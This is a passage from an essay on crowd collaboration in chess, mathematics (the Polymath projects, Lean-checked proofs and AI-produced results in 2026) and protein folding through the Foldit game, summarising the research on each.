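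The World had also drawn earlier games. Carlsen drew a similar game in 2002, at age 11. Anand drew with more than 5,000 Chess.com members while he was world champion, but he was also playing 19 other opponents. Rensch, in *World Champ Draws Match vs World!*, put the crowd's usual strength above 2650, the level of a strong grandmaster. The later defeats make this hard to believe as a general estimate. A crowd's strength seems to depend heavily on whether strong players take part and whether the others listen to them.

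Computer help could also explain a good result. By 2025 a free chess program on a phone could beat Carlsen. Chess.com bans such help during games, but with 24 hours per move a voter can easily check a position at home unnoticed. A few people who did this and argued well on the forum could have strengthened the whole team. But most voters clearly didn't use a program. A third of them chose the bishop move on move 5, which any modern program immediately shows loses a piece.

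### What people add to a chess program

When Kasparov played the World, a person could still improve on a program's moves. Kasparov praised one of his assistants for knowing when to trust the computer and when to ignore it. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could use any mixture of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. They compared the programs' suggestions and had the programs analyse some positions more closely where needed. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than strong players or fast machines.

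One tournament is thin evidence for such a broad lesson, but human-computer teams continued to do well in freestyle events for some years. These teams were small, so their success is better evidence about how to use a program than about crowds. Their success also depended on the programs making mistakes that a person could notice.

Such mistakes are now very rare. The best chess programs are rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists, while Carlsen was rated 2,837 when he played the World. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a 700-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of under 2%.

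Suppose a program makes a real mistake once in 1,000 moves. A skilled player suspects ten of the 1,000 moves, including the bad one. Overruling the program all ten times fixes one mistake and replaces nine good moves with moves that are probably worse. The player would do better to have the program analyze those ten positions for longer. The 2005 winners did roughly this, and it still works in principle. But programs can also allocate extra time to particular positions without human help, so the person's advantage there is shrinking too.

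Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, is the best place to look for what people can still add to computer play. Its international federation allows computer help, and nearly all games at the top level now end in draws. This doesn't quite prove that the players contribute nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a very useful human partner can't win unless the opponent makes a mistake. People can still choose openings that lead to unusual positions, where a program is more likely to misjudge something. But the draws leave little room for a person to make a difference, and even less for a crowd of weaker players.

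Letting a crowd choose among a computer's suggestions can be worse than letting the computer choose. In November 2024, 106,638 people voted on moves against the grandmaster Hans Niemann, and an AI system offered them "Grandmaster", "Advanced" and "Amateur" suggestions. World Chess, which helped organise the game, says they had 30 seconds per move. *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024) reports that Niemann won. A top program playing at full strength would almost certainly have beaten him, so either the organisers weakened the suggestions to make it a contest or the voters picked the wrong ones.

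Crowds still contribute to computer chess by improving the programs before a game starts. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, is free software that anyone can propose changes to. Volunteers lend their computers to play thousands of test games between the old and new versions, and the developers keep a change if the new version wins enough of them, so nobody has to vote on whether the change looks good.

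## Dividing a research problem: Polymath and computer-checked mathematics

Unlike a chess crowd, people working on a theorem can follow several ideas at once and drop the ones that fail. A proof can also be correct without majority support. But a hard proof can take years of concentrated thought, and mathematicians have usually worked alone or with a few colleagues, so it wasn't obvious that a crowd could help.

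In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal (often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics), proposed on his blog to test whether a large group could solve a research problem together. He was interested in problems that don't obviously split into parts, unlike the search for a new largest prime, which thousands of home computers can share. He thought a large group would be more likely to include someone who has the lucky idea, and would also know more tricks. One member might recognise at once that a statement is false, when a person working alone would need weeks.

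Nielsen, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, quotes most of the proposal, including its twelve ground rules. Participants should post small, half-formed ideas instead of going away for two weeks to work something out. Technical results should be modules, short statements that others can use without understanding the proof. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion. Gowers expected that people who feared having their ideas stolen would be more afraid of posting an idea too late than of sharing it, since every comment was public. He hoped the group could solve a problem with "no single individual having to think all that hard".

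### The first project

The problem Gowers chose is about a generalised version of noughts and crosses. On the ordinary 3 × 3 board, removing the three squares on one diagonal makes it impossible to complete a line, because every row, every column and both diagonals lose a square. Removing only two isn't enough, since each of the three rows needs a gap. So at most six of the nine squares, or 67%, can stay. The density Hales–Jewett theorem extends this to boards with more dimensions. It says that as the number of dimensions grows, the share of squares that can stay without leaving a complete line shrinks towards zero. (The full theorem is stronger, because it considers only some of the lines.)

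Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used difficult methods from another field, ergodic theory. Gowers wanted a direct proof by combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He picked the problem partly because closely related theorems already had such proofs, so this one probably had one too (Rehmeyer, 2010, *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*). He offered an approach that he hadn't managed to make work, and aimed to prove the theorem only for boards with three squares to a side.

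The project, later called Polymath1, began on 1 February 2009 and drew nearly 300 substantive comments in its first week. About every hundred comments, Gowers or Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, summarised the discussion. Six weeks in, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The group had the outline of a proof for boards of every size, using a different approach from the one he had suggested. Writing up the proof took closer to six months, according to *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project.

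Gowers compared working on Polymath to driving a car instead of pushing it. He told Rehmeyer that a lone researcher may explore an idea in great detail before seeing why it can't work, but in a group somebody often sees the reason quickly.

People did have to think hard, though. Ryan O'Donnell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, spent four or five hours a day coming up with "some small idea or question to ask". By Rehmeyer's count 27 people commented, but the group narrowed to about six once it had found a promising approach. If all six kept O'Donnell's hours for six weeks, they put in about 1,100 hours, roughly as much as two experts working full-time for a few months. Nobody compared the project with such a team, so Polymath1 is good evidence that open collaboration can be fast, but weak evidence that it beats a small expert team given the same hours.

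Gowers had hoped for a much bigger crowd. In a post that Nielsen quotes, he admitted he hadn't foreseen that people would need to grasp the whole strategy of the proof before they could add even a small piece. Boris Bukh, also at Cambridge, made important early contributions but left after a few days because the project took too much time and he felt he was duplicating other people's work. Someone who joined Polymath1 late had to read hundreds of comments, whereas a latecomer to the team playing Kasparov needed only the current position and Irina Krush's analysis tree. The Polymath1 problem was hard to split into separate parts, so the time it took to keep up limited the size of the group.

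### A production line for prime gaps

The eighth project's problem was much easier to divide. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 70,000,000 apart. The twin prime conjecture is the same statement with 2 in place of 70,000,000, and before Zhang nobody had proved such a statement for any number. Zhang hadn't tried to make his number as small as possible, and other mathematicians soon started lowering it.

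The bound comes from sliding a pattern along the number line. The pattern (0, 2, 6), for example, lands on the primes 5, 7 and 11, and later on 11, 13 and 17. Some patterns can't keep landing entirely on primes. With (0, 2, 4), one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if there is no prime that always divides at least one of its numbers. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern of $k$ = 3,500,000 numbers lands on at least two primes infinitely often. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the pattern. Finding a narrower admissible pattern of the same length therefore lowers the bound, and so does proving that a smaller $k$ is enough.

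The first improvements took very little effort. Tao spent a few minutes on the problem, got the bound down to 58,885,998 and tried to return to his other research, but the chance of holding a world record after ten minutes' work kept drawing him back. As people read further into Zhang's paper, they organised themselves into five groups:

| Group | Its work | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Type I and II estimates | Improved two of Zhang's three estimates of how evenly primes are spread | Sharper estimates |
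| Type III estimates | Improved the other one | A sharper estimate |
| Combinatorics | Merged all three | One overall estimate |
| Sieve | Worked out how long a pattern the overall estimate requires | A smaller $k$ |
| Patterns | Searched for the narrowest admissible pattern of that length | A new bound |

Polymath's retrospective compares this to a factory production line. The people searching for patterns needed only $k$ from the other groups, so they didn't have to understand the estimates. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wasn't an expert in this branch of number theory, but he joined because finding the patterns was a self-contained problem that suited his computing skills. Thomas Engelsma contributed a database of narrow patterns he had computed more than a decade earlier. For several weeks the bound fell almost daily.

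| What changed | $k$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's original proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Simple numerical tuning | 2,947,442 | 48,112,378 |
| A better formula in the sieve | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| Constants from a paper by János Pintz, corrected | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| New estimates, by the end of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

Soon after the group found the better sieve formula, somebody pointed out that other mathematicians had already derived it. Tao considers this one of the format's advantages, because with so many readers, someone usually knows the relevant literature.

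The project probably saved time. Pease and colleagues quote the science writer Ball (2014), who thought that getting the bound so low through many small separate papers might have taken years. Philippe Michel, whose team improved the Type III estimates, says that without the project they would most likely never have published that improvement and would have forgotten it.

In October 2013 James Maynard, a junior researcher with no permanent job, announced a bound of 600. He had stayed away from Polymath's approach to avoid competing with it. Returning to ideas he had had several months earlier, he found a simpler method that didn't need Polymath's estimates. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Maynard joined the project for a second phase, which lowered the bound to 246 in 2014. Much of that gain came from running his calculations on a larger scale, and the estimates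 from the first phase were difficult to combine with his method.

The size of the reductions is a misleading way to compare the crowd with Maynard. The crowd cut Zhang's number by a factor of 15,000 and Maynard cut the crowd's by a factor of about 8, but the early reductions were easy and Maynard's method was new. Pace Nielsen, who took part in the second phase, ranks that method among the top advances in this field in half a century. The crowd was very good at improving a method that somebody else had invented. It might have been less likely to invent a new one, since people who can set a record today have little reason to spend months on an approach that may lead nowhere. But one episode can't establish that, particularly when Tao found much the same method while running the project.

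### Projects that fell short

Fifteen more projects followed the first, and Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, count six that reached a peer-reviewed paper. One published project, Polymath4, missed its goal of finding a fast way to find large primes without relying on chance. In practice, people test large random numbers until they find a prime, which works well but comes with no guarantee. Polymath4 produced a modest partial result, but didn't beat the best guaranteed method already known.

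Polymath7 worked on the "hot spots" conjecture, which is that as heat spreads through a thin, insulated plate, the hottest and coldest points eventually end up on the edge. Participants tried to prove this for triangles whose angles are all less than 90 degrees. The project started well and then stalled. According to the retrospective, stalled projects usually had promising ideas but ran into obstacles nobody could get past, and then too few people stayed interested. One mathematician later used some of Polymath7's ideas in a separate paper, with permission.

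Polymath5 is harder to classify, because the project failed to solve its problem but contributed to the eventual solution. It began in January 2010 with a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about endless lists of +1s and −1s. Suppose you pick a step length and add up the terms at that spacing, such as every third one. Can a list keep these running totals within a fixed limit, whatever the step? The list +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on works for a step of one, since the total is always 0 or 1. But a step of two picks out only the −1s, and the total falls forever. Erdős suspected that no list works for every step. The group found striking patterns by computer and proved some theoretical results, but did not solve the problem. Tao solved it himself in 2015, using ideas from the project's public record.

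Sutherland credits Polymath8's success partly to a famous problem, a falling bound that showed progress, sub-problems that people could attack in parallel, and a very capable leader. The stalled projects had no obvious equivalent of that bound. When a proof is 80% complete, participants can't tell whether the last step is easy or impossible. Still, six papers from fifteen projects may not be a bad rate, since most ordinary attempts at hard problems also fail, and mathematicians seldom announce those attempts publicly beforehand.

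### How much of it was a crowd?

In *The Polymath Project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the comments from the first Polymath project and found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the content, but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. Aron adds in *How to build the global mathematics brain* (2011) that a comment's importance didn't depend on the writer's academic seniority. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, couldn't follow all the advanced arguments, so he explored a puzzle about coins in triangular grids. The puzzle didn't relate to the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but Aron reports that Dyer's work on it contributed significantly to the final proof.

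Gargiulo and colleagues studied five Polymath projects that led to papers. In four of them the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, and in Polymath4 the most active 20% did. The researchers counted a post as innovative if its mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts and then recurred in later ones. In Polymath1, 4 and 8 the most active people wrote a larger share of the innovative posts than of all posts, but in Polymath5 occasional contributors did. This measures how much a post influenced later discussion, not whether its mathematics was correct.

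They also found that the most active people posted more on days when more occasional contributors were around, and concluded that these visitors made the regulars more productive. Across all five projects, days with twice as many people had about 2.75 times as many posts. But a breakthrough would attract visitors and also make the regulars post more, so the visitors may not have caused the extra posts.

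A more telling comparison uses the "mini-polymaths", in which Tao invited people to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved every one within 48 hours. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, found that a smaller share of the participants did most of the work on research problems than on Olympiad problems. Dozens of people took part in both, so the difference probably has more to do with the problems than with who turned up. Anyone with the right background can understand an Olympiad problem in a few minutes, but keeping up with a research project takes weeks. (Longer projects also give casual participants more time to drop out, which could produce some of the same pattern.)

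So harder problems seem to leave less for a crowd to do. Polymath8 had perhaps a dozen or two active participants, and Emmanuel Kowalski, who was one of them, thought it felt closer to a standard collaboration, except that anybody could join at any time. Letting anybody join mattered a lot, because no organiser would have thought to invite Dyer, and few would have known about Engelsma's database. As in Kasparov's 1999 game, open participation mainly helped to find a few useful people, and a strong coordinator combined what they found.

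Tao told Aron that the coordinator doesn't have to be a leading mathematician, only somebody willing to put in the time. The two most successful projects don't show whether he is right, because Gowers and Tao led one and Tao led the other. Their fame probably attracted students who wanted to work with them. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a Polymath-style programme that MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving have run since 2016, posing a few unsolved problems each year. The organisers choose approachable problems, which suggests that the format can continue without a famous mathematician if the problems are easier.

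Working in public also has drawbacks that may keep people away. Pace Nielsen, who didn't yet have tenure, found that colleagues admired his "bravery" in making mistakes where so many mathematicians could see them. Both he and Maynard warned that hiring or tenure committees might give junior researchers little credit for taking part.

### Letting software check the work

When the first phase of Polymath8 ended, the participants combined their results into a 163-page paper. No one had needed to know all of it during the research. Wouter Castryck, from the patterns group, found it somewhat uncomfortable to be a co-author of arguments he hadn't fully grasped. Kowalski checked the whole text line by line and found one minor mistake, and the referees then found a few more. Kowalski thought a paper of this kind could have serious errors without a strong leader like Tao. Dividing the work had sped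 up the research, but somebody still had to check that the parts were right and fitted together.

A proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formally written proof, removes most of this burden. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language. Lean translates both into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. The result is the same whether a professor, a stranger or another program wrote the proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended, so people still have to read the statement, even if they never read the proof.

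Tao launched a large test of this approach in September 2024. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers studied 4,694 simple algebraic laws. Each law is an equation that uses an operation, written ◇, at most four times. One example is $x ◇ y = y ◇ x$, which means that order doesn't matter. The operation could be addition, subtraction or an arbitrary table of results. For every ordered pair of different laws, the volunteers sought to determine whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. At one a minute, a person would need about 180 working years to answer them.

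A single example can answer "no". Suppose an operation on the numbers 0 and 1 always returns whichever comes first. It obeys the law $x ◇ x = x$, since 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1. But 0 ◇ 1 = 0 while 1 ◇ 0 = 1, so that law doesn't imply $x ◇ y = y ◇ x$. The same operation shows that no law it obeys can imply any law it breaks, which settles many questions at once. "Yes" answers can also be combined, because if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. With these shortcuts, the volunteers needed Lean proofs for only about 600,000 of the answers, under 3% of the total. Programs outside Lean worked out the rest from these.

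The project finished its main task on 14 April 2025, with more than fifty contributors. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs instead of just checking them, could find all the "yes" proofs it needed. Computers also tested huge numbers of operations as possible counterexamples. People thought of new families of operations for the computers to search, made machine proofs readable, and built the tools used to coordinate the project. They also worked on about two dozen "no" answers that each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest was showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817, which took several contributors several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

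Because Lean checked the proofs, the organisers could accept them from strangers. They also used software to manage the tasks. A contributor claimed a task by commenting, and the software stopped anyone else from claiming it at the same time. In an earlier project, Tao had kept the task list by hand. People still reviewed contributions, since Lean wouldn't detect, say, a programming error that filled the list of open questions with nonsense.

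One question resisted everyone. The volunteers also asked which implications hold if the operation acts on only finitely many objects, and they couldn't decide whether law 677 then implies law 255:

$$\text{E677: } x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) \qquad \text{E255: } x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x$$

They knew that the implication fails for some infinite operation, and guessed that it also fails for a finite one. Swapping the operation's two inputs gives a second pair of laws with the same answer, so two of the finite answers were missing. The question was still open in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026).

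A crowd may no longer be necessary for most of this work. Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, describes a single program that settled 199 of 200 questions of the same type in a competition, with a Lean proof for each answer, and placed sixth. Its designer could learn from the project, so this isn't a fair comparison between one person and fifty. The program also had limited success with counterexamples that need infinitely many objects, and some of the project's hardest cases were of that kind. Software now seems able to handle the routine questions in this sort of mathematics, and a crowd would mainly be useful for the few dozen that are left.

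### What AI took over in 2026

Knowing the literature was the first of Polymath's advantages that AI clearly reproduced. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke report using GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten of Erdős's problems that an online list hadn't marked as solved. For most problems on that list, at least one professional mathematician had searched for a solution and found nothing. A reader of Polymath8 had helped that project in the same way by recognising the sieve formula.

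AI now solves open problems as well. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. A company with enough computers can try every problem at that success rate instead of choosing carefully among them, as a mathematician would have to.

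The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. People have to read the other 400 or so. Kowalski faced the same problem on a far smaller scale, with 163 pages.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI did more than find counterexamples to other people's conjectures. Counterexamples made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

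Teams of AI agents have also taken over large divided projects. In his 2009 proposal, Gowers mentioned the classification of finite simple groups as work naturally suited to a huge collaboration. That proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by Axiom Math staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. Volunteers formalising Fermat's Last Theorem had adopted the Equational Theories Project's system for sharing out tasks, but the first complete computer-checked proof came from Anthropic. Its paper *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

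These systems reproduce most of what made Polymath fast. They can draw on a great deal of literature, try many small ideas and quickly discard the bad ones, and work on separate parts in parallel without career concerns such as tenure. Agents that share a model may make the same mistakes and miss the same ideas. Shared mistakes do less damage in mathematics than in forecasting, because Lean rejects a wrong proof however many agents agree with it. A human participant could still help by supplying an idea the agents all missed, or by contributing unpublished material, as Engelsma did.

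Many mathematicians think understanding matters more than the number of problems solved. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Polymath1 fits this view, because mathematicians already knew its theorem was true and Gowers wanted a better explanation of why.

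An open project can also help the people who follow it understand the mathematics. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate in Memphis, never contributed to Polymath8, but he and his classmates started a weekly seminar to learn the theory behind it. A finished proof from an AI wouldn't have given them the same view of mathematicians at work, including their failed attempts. But an AI can patiently explain a proof to anyone who asks, and Castryck's discomfort shows that human collaborators don't always understand their own paper.

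People and AI can also share the work. In Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a successor to the original Polymath projects, AI manages the discussion, contributes ideas and verifies proofs. One of the project's aims is to simplify theorems that mathematicians have already proved, as Polymath1 did.

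## Searching with an automatic score: Foldit and protein structure

The stalled Polymath projects had no good way to measure how close they were to a proof. But in some scientific problems, such as working out the shape of a protein, a computer can score every attempt almost immediately, and a crowd can keep improving its best one.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules. The chain often has a hundred or more of them, and it folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids determines how the chain folds, but predicting the shape from the order is hard because so many shapes are possible. If each link in a chain of 100 could point in only three directions, there would be $3^{100}$ shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and real chains are more flexible.

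A program can score a candidate shape by estimating its energy. The energy rises when atoms are too close together, for example, and falls when oily parts of the chain are buried away from water. The natural shape almost always has the lowest energy, so the task is to find the lowest-energy shape. Rosetta, a program developed largely in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was among the best at this. But it could get stuck in a shape that any small change made worse, even when a very different shape would have scored much better.

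### How Foldit works

Rosetta needed more computing power than the laboratory had room for, so Baker's group asked volunteers to run it on their home computers, with a screen saver that showed the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the computer. His group and a team of computer scientists then turned the program into an online game, Foldit.

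*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) describes how Foldit works. Players get a badly folded protein and a fixed time to improve it. They can pull the chain around with the mouse, attach "rubber bands" that draw two parts together, and freeze the parts they want to keep. They can also run simplified versions of Rosetta's tools. "Shake" rearranges the side branches of the amino acids, "wiggle" makes small adjustments that lower the energy, and "rebuild" replaces a stretch of the chain. The game highlights colliding atoms, empty spaces and oily parts that stick out. The score is Rosetta's energy with the sign reversed, so lower energy earns more points.

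Players compete alone or in teams. Teammates share half-finished structures, and some specialise in early moves while others do the final polishing. Players can also save a series of steps as a "recipe" for others to run or modify. Few of the top players worked in biochemistry.

The organisers look at the structures with the highest scores, so thousands of bad attempts do no harm. They don't average the structures or put them to a vote.

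### Ten puzzles against Rosetta

Cooper and colleagues gave players and Rosetta the same ten proteins, whose true structures were not yet public. They measured each model's error with the root mean square deviation:

$$\text{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between an amino acid's position in the model and its true position, once the two structures are lined up as well as possible. The table compares the best-scoring model from each side.

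| Amino acids in the protein | Players' error (Å) | Rosetta's error (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 102 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 116 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 136 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 158 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 81 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 135 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 105 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 118 | 10.6 | 5.7 |

The researchers counted five wins for the players, three rough ties and two losses. On average the two sides were almost level (4.4 Å against 4.5 Å), mainly because the players' last model was very bad. But Rosetta's model of that protein was basically wrong too, and the players' two best models were far better than anything Rosetta produced. Because the players were using Rosetta's tools, the test compared people plus Rosetta with Rosetta alone.

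One of the losses was on the shortest protein, which players had to fold from a straight chain. They could in principle have reached the right shape with Foldit's tools, but they had trouble finding it from a starting point so different from it. They did much better at repairing a structure that was already partly right.

### Why people could beat the program

Programs of this kind do accept some steps that raise the energy, since otherwise they would stop at the first dip they reached. A common rule accepts a rise of $\Delta E$ with probability

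$$P=e^{-\Delta E/T}$$

where $T$ sets how tolerant the search is. With $T = 1$, the program accepts a rise of 2 about 14% of the time. If the only way to a better shape takes five such rises in a row, it gets through about once in 22,000 attempts. A player who sees that part of the chain is in the wrong place can make all five moves on purpose.

Something like this happened with the 99-link protein, in which one strand at the end of a sheet had swapped places with its neighbour. The top player unravelled part of the structure, let the score get much worse, moved the strand across and tidied up, within about two hours. Rosetta tried some half-swapped shapes but discarded them for their high energy, and its best-scoring model ended up slightly further from the true structure than the starting structure was. Only 8% of the players managed the swap, but that was enough because the score identified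 them.

Players could also judge a structure as a whole. When Cooper and colleagues gave them ten starting models of another protein, players picked the one closest to its true structure and improved it. The home computers running Rosetta all searched in the same way, but each player, Cooper told Scientific American, had "their own algorithm, in a sense".

### The monkey virus protein

Foldit's best-known success involved a protein from the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. The protein is a protease, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, and the virus needs it to mature. HIV has a similar protease, which many AIDS drugs block.

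Crystallographers find a protein's structure by shining X-rays through a crystal of the protein and recording the scattered waves. The recording shows how strong each wave is but not where its peaks fall, and a computer needs both to reconstruct the structure. One method, molecular replacement, estimates the positions of the peaks from a model of similar shape. The model has to be quite accurate, and nobody had one that worked for this protease.

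Researchers had tried for more than a decade to solve the protein's structure. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that molecular replacement failed with all the available programs and every known structure of a related protease. Related proteases normally work in pairs, so the researchers had added a molecule meant to make this one pair up, but it stayed single in the crystal. A rough structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) didn't work either, nor did a new Rosetta-based method that had solved more than half of the comparable cases.

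In *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease*, Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues (2011) gave Foldit players the ten versions of the NMR structure and three weeks to work on them. The players produced over a million models. On a team called the Contenders, a player named spvincent greatly improved the starting structure, grabhorn then improved its core, and mimi tucked in a loop that had been sticking out. Mimi's model was good enough for molecular replacement. Within hours, standard software had shown that the solution was almost certainly right, and the researchers finished the structure a few days later.

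Comparing the players' three weeks with the crystallographers' ten years would be unfair, because the crystallographers had also grown the crystals and collected the data, and they were not working on this one protein for the whole decade. The researchers also picked it from a list of unsolved cases because a small, single protein suited the game. But the evidence that the players succeeded is excellent, because the X-ray data confirmed their model independently of the game's score. Both experts and the best software had failed with the same data. Three players reached the solution by building on each other's work, within a very large crowd.

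### When players got stuck

The same paper describes much weaker results for Foldit players in CASP9, the 2010 round of a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein structures before they become public. When related proteins had known structures, the best groups made better use of those structures than the players did.

The players had no related structure to copy, so they started from Rosetta's predictions. Rosetta had already minimised the energy of these predictions, so almost any change lowered the score, and the players mostly made tiny adjustments to shapes that were wrong. Rejecting models that stayed too close to the starting structure didn't help much.

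For the last puzzle, the researchers deliberately spoiled the parts of the starting structure that were probably wrong. This made the starting score poor enough for players to explore, and their model of the hardest target in its category was the best of any group's. The later monkey virus puzzle also started from structures with bad scores. So a better starting score could make it harder for the crowd to find the right answer.

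In one exception, a good starting model did help. Rosetta had produced a nearly correct model of a protein but ranked it fourth among its five models. A Foldit team recognised it as the best, corrected the position of one end and made the most accurate prediction of any group.

### Recipes that players wrote

If players search better than a program, an obvious next step is to program their methods. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) studied three and a half months in which 721 players ran 5,488 different recipes 158,682 times in total.

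The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, was one player's modification of another player's recipe. It weakens the repulsion between atoms so the chain can squeeze together, restores it so the chain relaxes, and repeats this several times. Baker's laboratory was developing nearly the same method, Fast Relax, but hadn't yet published it.

The researchers compared the methods on 6,758 models of 62 proteins. Blue Fuse was more efficient than the method Rosetta had used since 2002, but Fast Relax was better still. They then rewrote Fast Relax using only the simplified tools available in the game. Blue Fuse was ahead of this version for the first 200 seconds, and players typically ran it for about two minutes. So the players matched specialists at a practical task with fewer tools, though the test measured energy, not closeness to the true structure. At the time, no recipe made top models without a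 person deciding when and where to use it.

### Players against crystallographers

Once crystallographers have recovered the missing wave information, they get an electron density map, a three-dimensional cloud that shows roughly where the atoms are. Somebody then has to fit the protein chain into it. When Foldit's developers first displayed such maps, players ignored them because their usual strategies scored better. Players started using the maps once the score included how well a model fitted the map.

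In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016), Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues had 469 Foldit players, 61 undergraduates, two trained crystallographers and two automatic programs compete to model the structure of a yeast protein. The best Foldit model came from a team in which one player made most of the moves and others refined the details. It fitted the X-ray data slightly better than either crystallographer's model and had the fewest colliding atoms of any entry.

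The players won only after their models were edited. Foldit made them model the whole chain, including floppy parts that hardly show up in the data, which everyone else could leave out. The organisers therefore cut the players' models down to the parts that the top crystallographer had modelled. This was a reasonable correction for a limitation of the game, but it gave the players an expert's judgement about what to leave out. The contest also compared the best of hundreds of players with the best of two experts. And Foldit's score includes more physics than the program the crystallographers used, so the software may deserve as much credit as the crowd. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that experts might benefit from using Foldit too.

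### Designing new proteins

Designing a protein reverses the task. The player invents a shape and then looks for a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it. In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues, 2019), players had a week for each puzzle and started from a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids.

At first, the players' best-scoring designs were long, stretched-out spirals with no core, which had very low energy but wouldn't fold into one stable shape. A sequence folds as designed only if every other shape it could take has a higher energy, and the score didn't account for that. The developers added rules that required a core, and players moved on to compact bundles of spirals. When the developers limited spirals to half of the protein, players made more varied designs that looked as good as an expert's, but many contained strained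 bends whose energy Rosetta had been underestimating. Scientists hadn't noticed the error because they usually built designs from pieces of natural proteins, which rarely contain such bends.

| Designs tested in the laboratory | Tested | Folded properly |
|---|---|---|
| Early spiral bundles | 12 | 6 (50%) |
| Mixed shapes, before the fix for strained bends | 37 | 4 (11%) |
| Mixed shapes, after the fix | 97 | 46 (47%) |
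| Total | 146 | 56 (38%) |

The change from 11% to 47% came from improving the score and the tools, not from finding better players. Scientists also corrected the Rosetta program they used themselves. So the players were useful for finding both good designs and designs the score wrongly rewarded.

The successful designs came from 36 players, and at least two people had worked together on 19 of the designs. The designs had 20 different overall shapes, one of which nobody had seen in nature. For one design, the researchers reconstructed a search by five players that branched at 17 points, whereas a typical automated search branches at two. The researchers solved the structures of four designs, and all four closely matched the players' models.

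The 38% is the success rate of a selected set of designs, not of an average player's design. Players made more than ten million models, according to the review *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (2021). Koepnick and colleagues took high-scoring models and some that players or staff had picked out, then rejected any that failed a computer prediction of how they would fold.

### After AlphaFold

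AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure directly from its sequence. It is a neural network trained on known structures that also uses patterns in related natural sequences. It outperformed dozens of research groups at CASP in 2018, and a rebuilt version was far more accurate in 2020.

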